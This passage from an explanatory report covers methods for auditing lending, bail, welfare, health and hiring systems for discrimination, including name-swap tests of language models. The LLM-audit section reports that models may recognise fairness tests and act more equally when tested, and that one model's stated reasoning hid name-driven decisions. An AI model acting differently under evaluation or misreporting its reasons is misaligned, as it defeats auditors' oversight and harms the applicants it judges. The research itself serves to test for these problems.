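The method requires that judges affect misconduct only through their release decisions, and that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges, where there are no data. It doesn't require judges to agree on which defendants are riskiest.

#### A gap of 7.9 points

The exact estimate of Δ is 7.9 percentage points. The raw gap in recommended release rates is 10.4 points, so 76% of it remains among defendants with the same misconduct potential. A simpler algorithm, modelled on a widely used risk assessment tool, produced a gap of 6.7 points.

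The estimate from released defendants alone, with no correction, was just 1.2 points lower, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. This comparison was possible because the algorithm recommended detaining some people whom the judges had released. It would not work for auditing the judges' own decisions, because they had released everyone in that sample. The correction was probably small in part because the judges released most defendants, so only about a quarter of the outcomes were missing. It would be risky to expect an equally small correction for a lender that refuses half of group B.

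Most of the 7.9-point gap came from defendants who would commit misconduct. Among those who would not, the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People who object mainly to the detention of harmless defendants will therefore find less support in the study than they might expect from its headline figure.

A positive Δ also does not establish a double standard. For the invented lender, the measure is 9.6 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3, or about 12.7 points, although the three-level version of that lender applied a single cut-off to everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull base their measure on disparate impact, not disparate treatment. Their companion paper on judges, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), says that such a gap would probably be necessary to win a disparate impact case but might not be sufficient.

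That paper found that judges released white defendants 6.8 points more often than Black defendants, and 4.2 points of the difference remained among people with the same misconduct potential. The 4.2-point estimate depends on how the researchers extended the trend. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, got 5.4 points with a straight line, 4.8 with a quadratic curve and 4.3 with a method that gives more weight to lenient judges.

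They then dropped the extension and calculated bounds. Suppose one judge releases 85% of defendants, and 27% of all that judge's defendants are released and commit misconduct. Anywhere from none to all of the other 15% might have committed misconduct if released, so the misconduct rate under full release is between 27% and 42%. If a second judge releases 75% and the corresponding figure is 28%, the range is 28% to 53%. Both judges see similar defendants, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, between 28% and 42%.

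With all the judges combined, the disparity in release decisions was between 4.0 and 8.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 9.6. This strongly supports the finding that a disparity exists, because the estimate no longer depends on how a line is extrapolated beyond the data. The finding applies to the judges' decisions, not to the algorithm's recommendations.

### Removing the disparity

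In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) later used the same judges to build risk scores without this kind of disparity. In their 2024 draft, a conventional score was 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

The score is a weighted sum of inputs, so the disparity in scores is the sum of each input's contribution. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential, and a conviction adds 8 points to the score. That input contributes 0.10 × 8, or 0.8 points, to the disparity. The researchers estimated the racial difference in each input among people with the same potential, subtracted it from Black defendants' values, and fitted a new model to the adjusted inputs.

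The new model eliminated the disparity and reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%. The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which had already reduced the error by about 12.5% before the researchers removed the disparity. Removing the disparity slightly reduced that gain, although the draft calls the combined result a "free lunch". When the researchers skipped the correction and built the adjusted models from released defendants alone, the remaining disparity was small and statistically insignificant. In New York, missing outcomes seem to have affected accuracy much more than they affected the measured gap between races.

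The method uses each defendant's race to adjust the inputs. A court might treat that as disparate treatment, even though the adjustment is meant to reduce disparate impact. The researchers say the law on this is unclear.

### When today's refusals shape tomorrow's data

A lender that never approves a certain kind of applicant never learns whether those applicants would have repaid, and they cannot build a repayment record. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10. The score rises by one after repayment, falls by one after default and stays the same after a refusal.

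Four existing learning methods that had outcomes only for accepted applicants produced gaps in true positive rates of 30 to 41 percentage points. Three of them were designed to respect fairness limits or other constraints, but the gap was always zero in the data available to them. The researchers' own method estimates the missing outcomes and encourages accepting more of the kinds of applicants the lender knows little about. Its gap was 3 points, about as small as the gap for a method with access to every outcome.

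It was also less profitable. The paper's measure of the lender's funds, which started at 1,000, was 1,246 for this method and about 1,625 to 1,630 for the four others. The simulation used real credit data, but its rules for how scores change are much simpler than real life. The researchers acknowledge that trying out uncertain decisions may not be feasible where the stakes are high.

### When no remedy is available

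Suppose the invented lender's software makes every decision, using a cut-off of 0.80 that has never changed. There are no loan officers whose decisions could be compared, no approved applicants resemble those well below the cut-off, and the lender refuses to approve anyone at random. The auditor then has no evidence about most of the refused applicants. If the lender had once accepted scores down to 0.70, its records would contain outcomes for people between 0.70 and 0.80, but still none for anyone below 0.70.

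Public authorities can face the same problem even when officials make the decisions. A child protection agency cannot leave children in possibly dangerous homes as an experiment. Variation between officials helps little if managers give the hardest cases to the most experienced staff, or if a small court has only a few judges to estimate a trend from.

An auditor in this position can still report selection rates and how approved applicants turned out, and can run the robust outcome test, but can report error rates only as a range. The auditor could also recommend that the lender start approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, where defaults cost it least, so that the next audit has some of their outcomes.

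## Checking what the recorded outcome measures

Even when a file contains an outcome for everyone, some of those outcomes may be wrong. Suppose the invented lender's software records a default whenever a payment is a week late, and 50 of the 460 B borrowers who repay in full pay late once because their employers pay them irregularly. The file then shows repayment rates of 82% for B and 92% for A. An outcome test would suggest that the lender is lenient towards group B, although the true rates are equal.

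The same error could hide a double standard. If 96% of B's borrowers really repaid, the robust outcome test would point to a stricter standard for B. But if 50 late payers were marked as defaulters, the recorded repayment rate would be 86% and the test would be inconclusive.

Label bias is a systematic error in the recorded outcome. A model fitted to this lender's file would give group B lower scores, and an auditor who compared those scores with the same file would find them well calibrated. The comparison would not reveal the error because the late payers count as defaulters in both the model's training data and the auditor's check.

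### One group inspected twice as often

In a hypothetical example, a welfare office has 1,000 claimants in each of two groups, M and N, and 100 in each group commit fraud. The office inspects claimants at random within each group, but it inspects twice as many from N as from M. Every inspection of a fraudulent claim uncovers the fraud.

| | Group M | Group N |
|---|---|---|
| Commit fraud | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
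| Inspected | 200 | 400 |
| Confirmed fraud | 20 | 40 |
| Confirmed ÷ all claimants | 2% | 4% |
| Confirmed ÷ inspected | 10% | 10% |

If the file labels everyone without a confirmed fraud as honest, a model fitted to it will rate group N as twice as risky. The model will pass a calibration check, because 4% of group N do have a confirmed fraud.

An even-handed tool, however, can look biased in an audit. Suppose a tool flags 100 people in each group, 60 of whom are committing fraud. The office has inspected a fifth of the people in M and two fifths of those in N, so it has confirmed only 12 of the 60 fraud cases in M and 24 of the 60 in N. An auditor would calculate a precision of 12% for M and 24% for N, and might conclude that the tool flags people in M on weaker evidence.

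The model's scores can also preserve the error. If the office divides next year's 600 inspections in proportion to the scores, it will again inspect 200 people from M and 400 from N, and again record 2% and 4%. If it carries out all 600 in N, the group with the higher scores, it will confirm 60 frauds there and none in M.

The last row of the table shows the problem only because the office inspected people at random. If inspectors had picked the most suspicious claims, the success rates would be subject to the same inframarginality problem as any outcome test.

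When an outcome is rare, a few missed cases can greatly distort its recorded rate. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) studied more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. At that rate, missing five frauds per 1,000 applications from one group would halve the group's recorded fraud rate.

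A field that records fraud can be misleading even if officials inspect every group equally. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British welfare algorithm that counted any inaccuracy in a claim as fraud, including honest mistakes. A group that found the forms harder to fill in would therefore look more dishonest.

### A health score that predicted spending

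American hospitals use software to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

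The tool uses a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict the cost of the patient's care in the following year. An audit that compared its scores with actual costs would have cleared it, because Black and white patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading tools, including this one, it also measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

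Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Diagnoses depend on access to doctors, but physical measurements also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

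Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than white patients' care. The researchers suggest several causes, including poverty, transport, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts cost accurately will understate how ill Black patients are.

The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They swapped healthier white patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

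That result comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no tool can know in advance. It therefore doesn't show the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, although *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents it that way. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models to predict different outcomes, the change was smaller, though still large.

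| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of outcome nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. Each model was still reasonably good at finding patients who ranked highly on the other two outcomes, so a developer comparing accuracy might have thought the choice unimportant.

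Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This replication is the strongest confirmation because it used different patients and the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the fault.

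Later studies have reused the hospital's data. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used the artificial version the original team released to protect patients' privacy. They kept cost as the outcome but removed past costs and demographic details from the inputs. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity method could identify the least biased of the three outcomes in the table using 1,024 records. That would let a hospital test its choice of outcome before building a full model.

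### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Tools such as COMPAS predict arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the offender. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites survey evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

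They also offer a way to test how much undetected offending could change an audit's results. The auditor assumes a number of hidden offenders and recalculates the rates twice, first with all of them among the people the tool flagged, then with all of them among the people it did not flag. In the welfare example, group M has 80 hidden fraudsters and 12 confirmed ones among its 100 flagged claimants, so its true precision could be from 12% to 92%. Group N has 60 hidden fraudsters, and its range is 24% to 84%. The apparent gap between 12% and 24% is therefore poor evidence against the tool.

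For COMPAS, the researchers assumed enough hidden reoffending by white defendants to make reoffending rates equal for Black and white defendants. Most ways of distributing this hidden reoffending among white defendants made the disparities larger than in the arrest data. This counts against the common argument that the unequal error rates only reflect unequal rates of reoffending. The researchers also assumed that there were no false arrests and, for simplicity, that the records of Black defendants were complete.

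Many researchers consider arrests for violence more trustworthy, because police have less discretion over whether to make them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of incidents with a Black offender.

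| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Most of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 89% of the people recorded as committing simple assault were Black, and police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In Nashville, those figures were 57% and 54%. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

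These data include only crimes that police knew about, and some forces may not have reported incidents without an arrest. Still, an auditor cannot assume that arrest data always exaggerate offending by Black people, because the direction of the error can differ between drug offenses and robbery, and between cities. Because few rapes lead to an arrest, a tool trained on arrests will also badly underestimate the risk from some sex offenders.

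Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show how adding information such as neighbourhood can make a prediction of crime worse. Suppose police make an arrest for one offence in two in one neighbourhood and one in four in another. If one person from each neighbourhood has been arrested twice, the first has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. If people's offending tends to move halfway towards an average of six, the first person will commit five offences next year and the second seven. But police will arrest the first person 2.5 times on average and the second 1.75 times. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will therefore rank the less active offender as the greater risk.

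Their general rule is to leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is linked to more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. Arrest data alone cannot show whether an input meets this condition, since the link with crime has to come from other evidence or an assumption.

### Past decisions as a stand-in for merit

An employer may have a good record of whom it hired but not of how well people do the job. Coston mentions an Amazon recruiting tool that penalised applications from women's colleges, and a tool at St George's Medical School that learned from past admissions to screen out women and racial minorities. The pymetrics models also depended on past hiring, because they learned from each client's current employees. If an auditor measures accuracy by agreement with past decisions, a tool that copies a prejudiced recruiter will score as highly accurate.

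Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out* that biased decisions can also produce a model with the opposite bias. In a variation on the invented lender, some applicants from A and B have identical files. Half of those in each group have a reliable guarantor, which the loan officer knows but the file omits. Applicants with a guarantor have a 90% chance of repaying and the others 70%, so the average is 80% in both groups. The officer requires at least a 65% chance of repayment from A applicants and 85% from B applicants, so he or she approves all of these A applicants but only the B applicants with guarantors.

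| What a new model learns to predict from these records | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, using approved applicants only | 80% | 90% |
| The officer's approval | 100% | 50% |
| Repayment, counting refused applicants as defaulters | 80% | 45% |

In the first row, the officer's prejudice makes group B look safer than it is, because only its best applicants got loans. A model with a cut-off of 0.85 would approve all of these B applicants and refuse all of these A applicants. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In the other two rows, the model reproduces the officer's bias. The welfare office made the third row's mistake by counting people it had never inspected as honest.

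The researchers tested the theory with more than 350,000 searches of pedestrians by New York police. They hid the officers' stated reasons from the model and selectively deleted searches to create data sets with different amounts of bias against Black people. As the bias increased, a model that predicted contraband among the people searched placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search itself, or treated everyone not searched as innocent, placed more Black people in that half.

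Reversal happens only under demanding conditions. The decision-maker must know something relevant that is missing from the file and must apply a different threshold to the group. The model must learn only from people whose outcomes were observed, and must have the group field or be able to reconstruct it from other inputs. The recorded outcomes must also be accurate. The health-cost case does not meet this last condition, because everyone had a recorded outcome but spending understated Black patients' needs. The condition also fails if officers plant evidence on some people or ignore it on others.

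The theorem shows only that more prejudice in the original decisions leads to more favourable predictions for the group. This reversal does not make a model fair, and in the lending example those predictions are too high.

When the recorded outcome is wrong, collecting more data can make matters worse. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which even fairly weak label bias could mean that a disadvantaged group fared better when its records were left out of the training data. The harm was greatest when other inputs strongly predicted who belonged to the group, because the model could then apply the false pattern specifically to that group.

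### Checks from measurement theory

Psychologists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. They call these things constructs, and say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply this approach to automated systems. They recommend one check of reliability, the first in the table, and seven of validity.

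| Check | What the auditor asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the measure stay the same when the construct has not changed? | A New York teacher's effectiveness score went from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year |
| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | Income is a believable first guess at social status |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests omit undetected crimes and include false arrests |
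| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures that researchers have already validated? | A teacher with excellent reviews got a low effectiveness score |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track something it should not? | Health-cost scores selected few Black patients despite their worse health |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that its makers did not build into it? | Patients with equal cost scores had unequal health |
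| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers know about the construct? | Low income usually goes with poor health, but many students with rich parents are exceptions |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Schools that judge teachers by test scores encourage them to teach to the test |

An auditor can use these checks without a perfect measure of the target. Blood tests are an incomplete measure of health, but they revealed the fault in the cost scores. The comparison works best when the second measure has different weaknesses from the first. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, and that this agreement would be falsely reassuring. They also stress that validity is a matter of degree, so an auditor should report how strong the evidence is instead of just calling a measure valid or invalid.

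Coston turns one of the checks, discriminant validity, into a statistical test that an organisation can run before it uses a model. For a university admissions model, the auditor chooses acceptable outcomes, such as grades and later employment, and an unacceptable one, such as gender. The auditor adjusts the scores to fit each outcome as well as possible and measures the remaining error. The model passes only if its error in predicting gender is significantly larger than its error in predicting each acceptable outcome. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race.

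Failing the test is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small to show a real difference. A model could also pass, by predicting supervisors' ratings much better than it predicts gender, and still inherit a bias in the ratings. The health-cost tool might well have passed such a test for race, since a tool can predict cost accurately without predicting race accurately.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. For the lender with the late-payment problem, the auditor could look up the final balance on every loan marked as a default, 60 in group A and 90 in group B. All 60 of the A borrowers would still owe money, but 50 of the 90 B borrowers would owe nothing.

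## Testing the system with matched applications

An auditor who can submit applications to a lender's system can test it for bias without knowing how any real applicant's loan turned out. The auditor writes an application, makes a copy that differs only in the applicant's name, and submits both. If the system keeps approving one version and refusing the other, the name must be the reason.

Decision records rarely establish cause this clearly, because two real applicants always differ in more than their names, and a regression can adjust only for differences recorded in the file. An auditor using matched applications tests a narrower question, whether the system reacts to one particular signal of group membership, but gets a firmer answer. That question is close to the legal question of disparate treatment.

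### From employers to software

According to Balakrishnan's *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2022), activists and researchers ran the earliest audit studies in the 1940s and 1950s to publicise discrimination that was still legal. These studies took a lot of work, and researchers later turned to correspondence studies, in which they send employers written applications from invented people.

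In the best-known matched-application study, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names (Cen and Alur, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*). Résumés with Black-sounding names were therefore about a third less likely to get a callback, not 50% less likely, as Balakrishnan mistakenly reports. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later ran the much larger experiment that Bommasani and colleagues compared with the pymetrics records. It found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

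Software is easier to test than people. Cen and Alur point out that to test a firm's recruiters directly, an auditor would have to gather them all and give them a stack of applications, and the recruiters might behave differently because they knew about the test. With software, the auditor can submit the same application under 40 names, one after another. The results will match how the system behaves in practice only if the auditor uses the same instructions and settings as the organisation, so Cen and Alur go too far when they say the match is guaranteed. Recent tests show how much instructions and settings can matter.

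### Counting the pairs

The system gives both versions the same answer in most pairs, so the auditor counts the pairs in which the answers differ, noting which version got the better one. Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs of résumés to GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI. In 953 pairs, only the résumé with the White-sounding name got a callback, and in 443, only the one with the Black-sounding name did. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

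McNemar's test shows whether chance could have produced such an uneven split. If *b* and *c* are the two counts, the statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Pairing makes the test more sensitive, because the two applicants in a pair have the same qualifications. With only 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, about 40 would favour the White-sounding name and 18 the Black-sounding one, and the statistic would be 7.6. The ordinary z-test, which ignores the pairing, would give a z of 1.7, which is not significant at the 5% level.

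Some systems also give different answers to the same file. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite research on a clinical system that chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% when the decision involved controlled drugs. If swapping the name changes 9% of such a system's decisions, the name may have had no effect. An auditor should therefore measure this noise by sending some files twice unchanged. The auditor should also compare how many decisions changed in favour of each name, as McNemar's test does, since random changes favour each about equally often.

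### What tests of language models have found

Most of the recent matched tests concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An employer can give one a résumé and a prompt (instructions in ordinary language) and ask for a rating or a yes-or-no answer.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and changed the name, title and pronouns to match. Eight models then rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally scored women moderately higher than men, and minority applicants moderately higher than White ones. Because the Texas district is racially diverse, the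 researchers swapped it for a mostly White one in West Virginia and retested GPT-3.5, with similar results. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on invented applicants for 6,006 real entry-level jobs. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Release | Callback rate | Only the White-sounding name called back | Only the Black-sounding name called back | Gap in points (White minus Black) |
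|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, and seven still did after a correction for testing 14 models. Most of the later models also favoured women.

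Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that changes in training caused it. Their evidence for the earlier generation comes from a single model, GPT-3.5. That model, possibly in a different version, favoured women and minority applicants in Gaebler and colleagues' test, so differences in the application files or the prompt may explain part of the change.

The gaps are also proportionally smaller than the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found. Employers in that study called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black-sounding names and 9.7% of those with White-sounding names, an impact ratio of 0.67. Llama-3.1-8B's gap was almost the same in percentage points, but its callback rates were much higher, so its ratio was 0.93. The only ratio below 0.8 in Gao and colleagues' results was between men and women. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, called men back at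 about 0.79 times the rate for women.

Newer models have shown less disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 on job applications, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients. They put 40 names on 12 files of each kind. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. In shortlisting for jobs, Black-sounding names did 0.2 percentage points worse than White-sounding ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 0.2 points better.

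A result like this is convincing only if the test could have detected a real disparity. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the emergency rankings to see whether their analysis would find them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. The analysis could therefore have missed small biases in rankings of borrowers or patients.

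Young and Matthews had 17 models, in 24 configurations, assess patients' pain and decide on treatment in written cases that differed only in the patient's identity. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction, and any differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker because the first of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

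### Why the results disagree

Details in the prompt can reveal a bias that a simpler test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés under different names, along with instructions not to discriminate. With short prompts, the models showed little or no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

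The gap persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted phrases such as "from all backgrounds" from Meta's description of its culture, so the cause remained unclear. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An auditor could not have found the disparity by reading these explanations instead of comparing the decisions.

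The models in that study are no longer current, but Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts were only a few sentences long and described no employer. Their results therefore do not show that current models would stay even-handed when given the longer prompts a real employer might use.

Results may also depend on whether a model rates applications one at a time or ranks them against each other. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models judge invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants on a five-point scale. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White claimants, and there was no clear difference between Black and White claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency care and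 did not find it. They could rule out a ranking penalty of that size for Black applicants only in hiring.

Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals were identical except for the names, the typical model always divided the money equally. When the appeals also told different stories, with names rotated so that no group got better stories overall, equal division almost disappeared and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may recognise an obvious bias test and treat the groups more equally because of it. But the average ignores the direction of each model's gap, so random variation inflates it, and different stories allow more random variation.

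As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran also tested applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models ranked these equally, as they did applications that differed only in the name. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described both kinds as a fairness test 89% of the time. Equal ranks may therefore mean only that the models treat identical files identically, as they should. The models almost never described a single application as a fairness test, so an auditor worried that a model will recognise the test can submit applications one at a time.

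Even a carefully designed test can give a misleading result. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, Black-sounding names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the schedule had accidentally assigned those names to weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

The measured gap can also depend on how a test signals group membership. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled race with a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. For eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced clear racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor using only one signal would have disagreed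 with the majority of signals about the gap's direction 32% of the time.

Names were a weak signal in that study. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users from their names only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, compared with 99% when the prompt stated their race. Gaebler and colleagues chose names that strongly suggested a group, and the models they tested usually identified the intended race more than 90% of the time. If a system's decisions don't change with the name, an auditor should check that the system associates the name with the group.

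### What identical files leave out

In an earlier variation, the invented lender approved 85% of applicants from the east of the city and 35% of those from the west, whatever their group. Suppose an auditor sends this lender pairs of applications with the same address and different names. Both applications in each pair get the same answer, so the lender passes, although its impact ratio is 0.67. The test doesn't detect the disparity because the address, which is a proxy for group, is the same in both applications. Any scoring model without a name field will also pass this test.

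The same can happen with a language model that isn't given the name. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teaching applications, and the ratios between groups barely changed. Statistical models could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what was left.

An auditor can also test clues to race other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. A college may also suggest prestige or location, so the researchers could not be certain that the models were reacting to race.

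Changing several clues at once helps only partly. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) replaced the protected traits and their close proxies together and flagged every decision that changed. The main test used census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful job application. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but did not raise the impact ratio to the legal threshold, because the traits Barach counted as merit, such as education and working hours, also carried information about group membership.

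The invented applicants may also differ from the real ones in ways that hide a bias. Suppose the cut-off for a loan is 0.80 and the lender's model takes 0.02 off the score of anyone with a name common in group B. If the auditor's applicants would otherwise score 0.60 or 0.95, this changes no decisions. But if 50 real B applicants would otherwise score between 0.80 and 0.82, nearly all of them are refused loans because of it. The auditor can reduce this risk by making pairs from real files close to the cut-off and recording scores as well as decisions.

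Competition between applicants is harder to reproduce. If an employer interviews the ten best candidates, the effect of a small penalty depends on who else applied. Balakrishnan also notes that callback studies do not cover who saw the advertisement or what happened at the interview.

### Can an auditor change only race?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to treating race or sex as a separate trait that researchers can alter while keeping everything else the same. They mainly criticize causal diagrams, in which arrows run from a person's sex to its supposed effects, such as the subject they choose to study. These diagrams assume modularity, which means that a researcher can change one link without changing the others. For this to hold, sex would have to mean the same thing in a world where it had no connection with what people study,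 earn or do at home.

They compare this with religion. Attending Sunday mass is part of what being Catholic is, not an effect of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown stone. A researcher can describe a Catholic who never goes to mass, but this does not isolate the effect of Catholicism without the mass.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex works the same way, using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s as an example. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap vanished when applicants were compared within departments, because women more often applied to the competitive ones. The standard causal analysis separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through choice of department. They reply that the association of some subjects with men is part of what sex means in society, and part of the reason people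 worry about discrimination.

Some critics believe that most interpretations of the classic audit study wrongly assume that two résumés with identical words are identical evidence. A two-year career break might suggest childcare on a woman's résumé and unemployment on a man's, so an auditor who changes the name can also change what the rest of the page suggests.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) takes up this argument, warning that such comparisons might require an incoherent theory of what race is. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) proposes letting other traits change along with group membership. A woman who earns £30,000 would be compared with a man who earns what she would have earned as a man, rather than with a man who earns £30,000. This avoids treating her income as unrelated to her sex, but it requires a causal model to estimate the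 man's income. That model still treats sex as a cause separate from its effects, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

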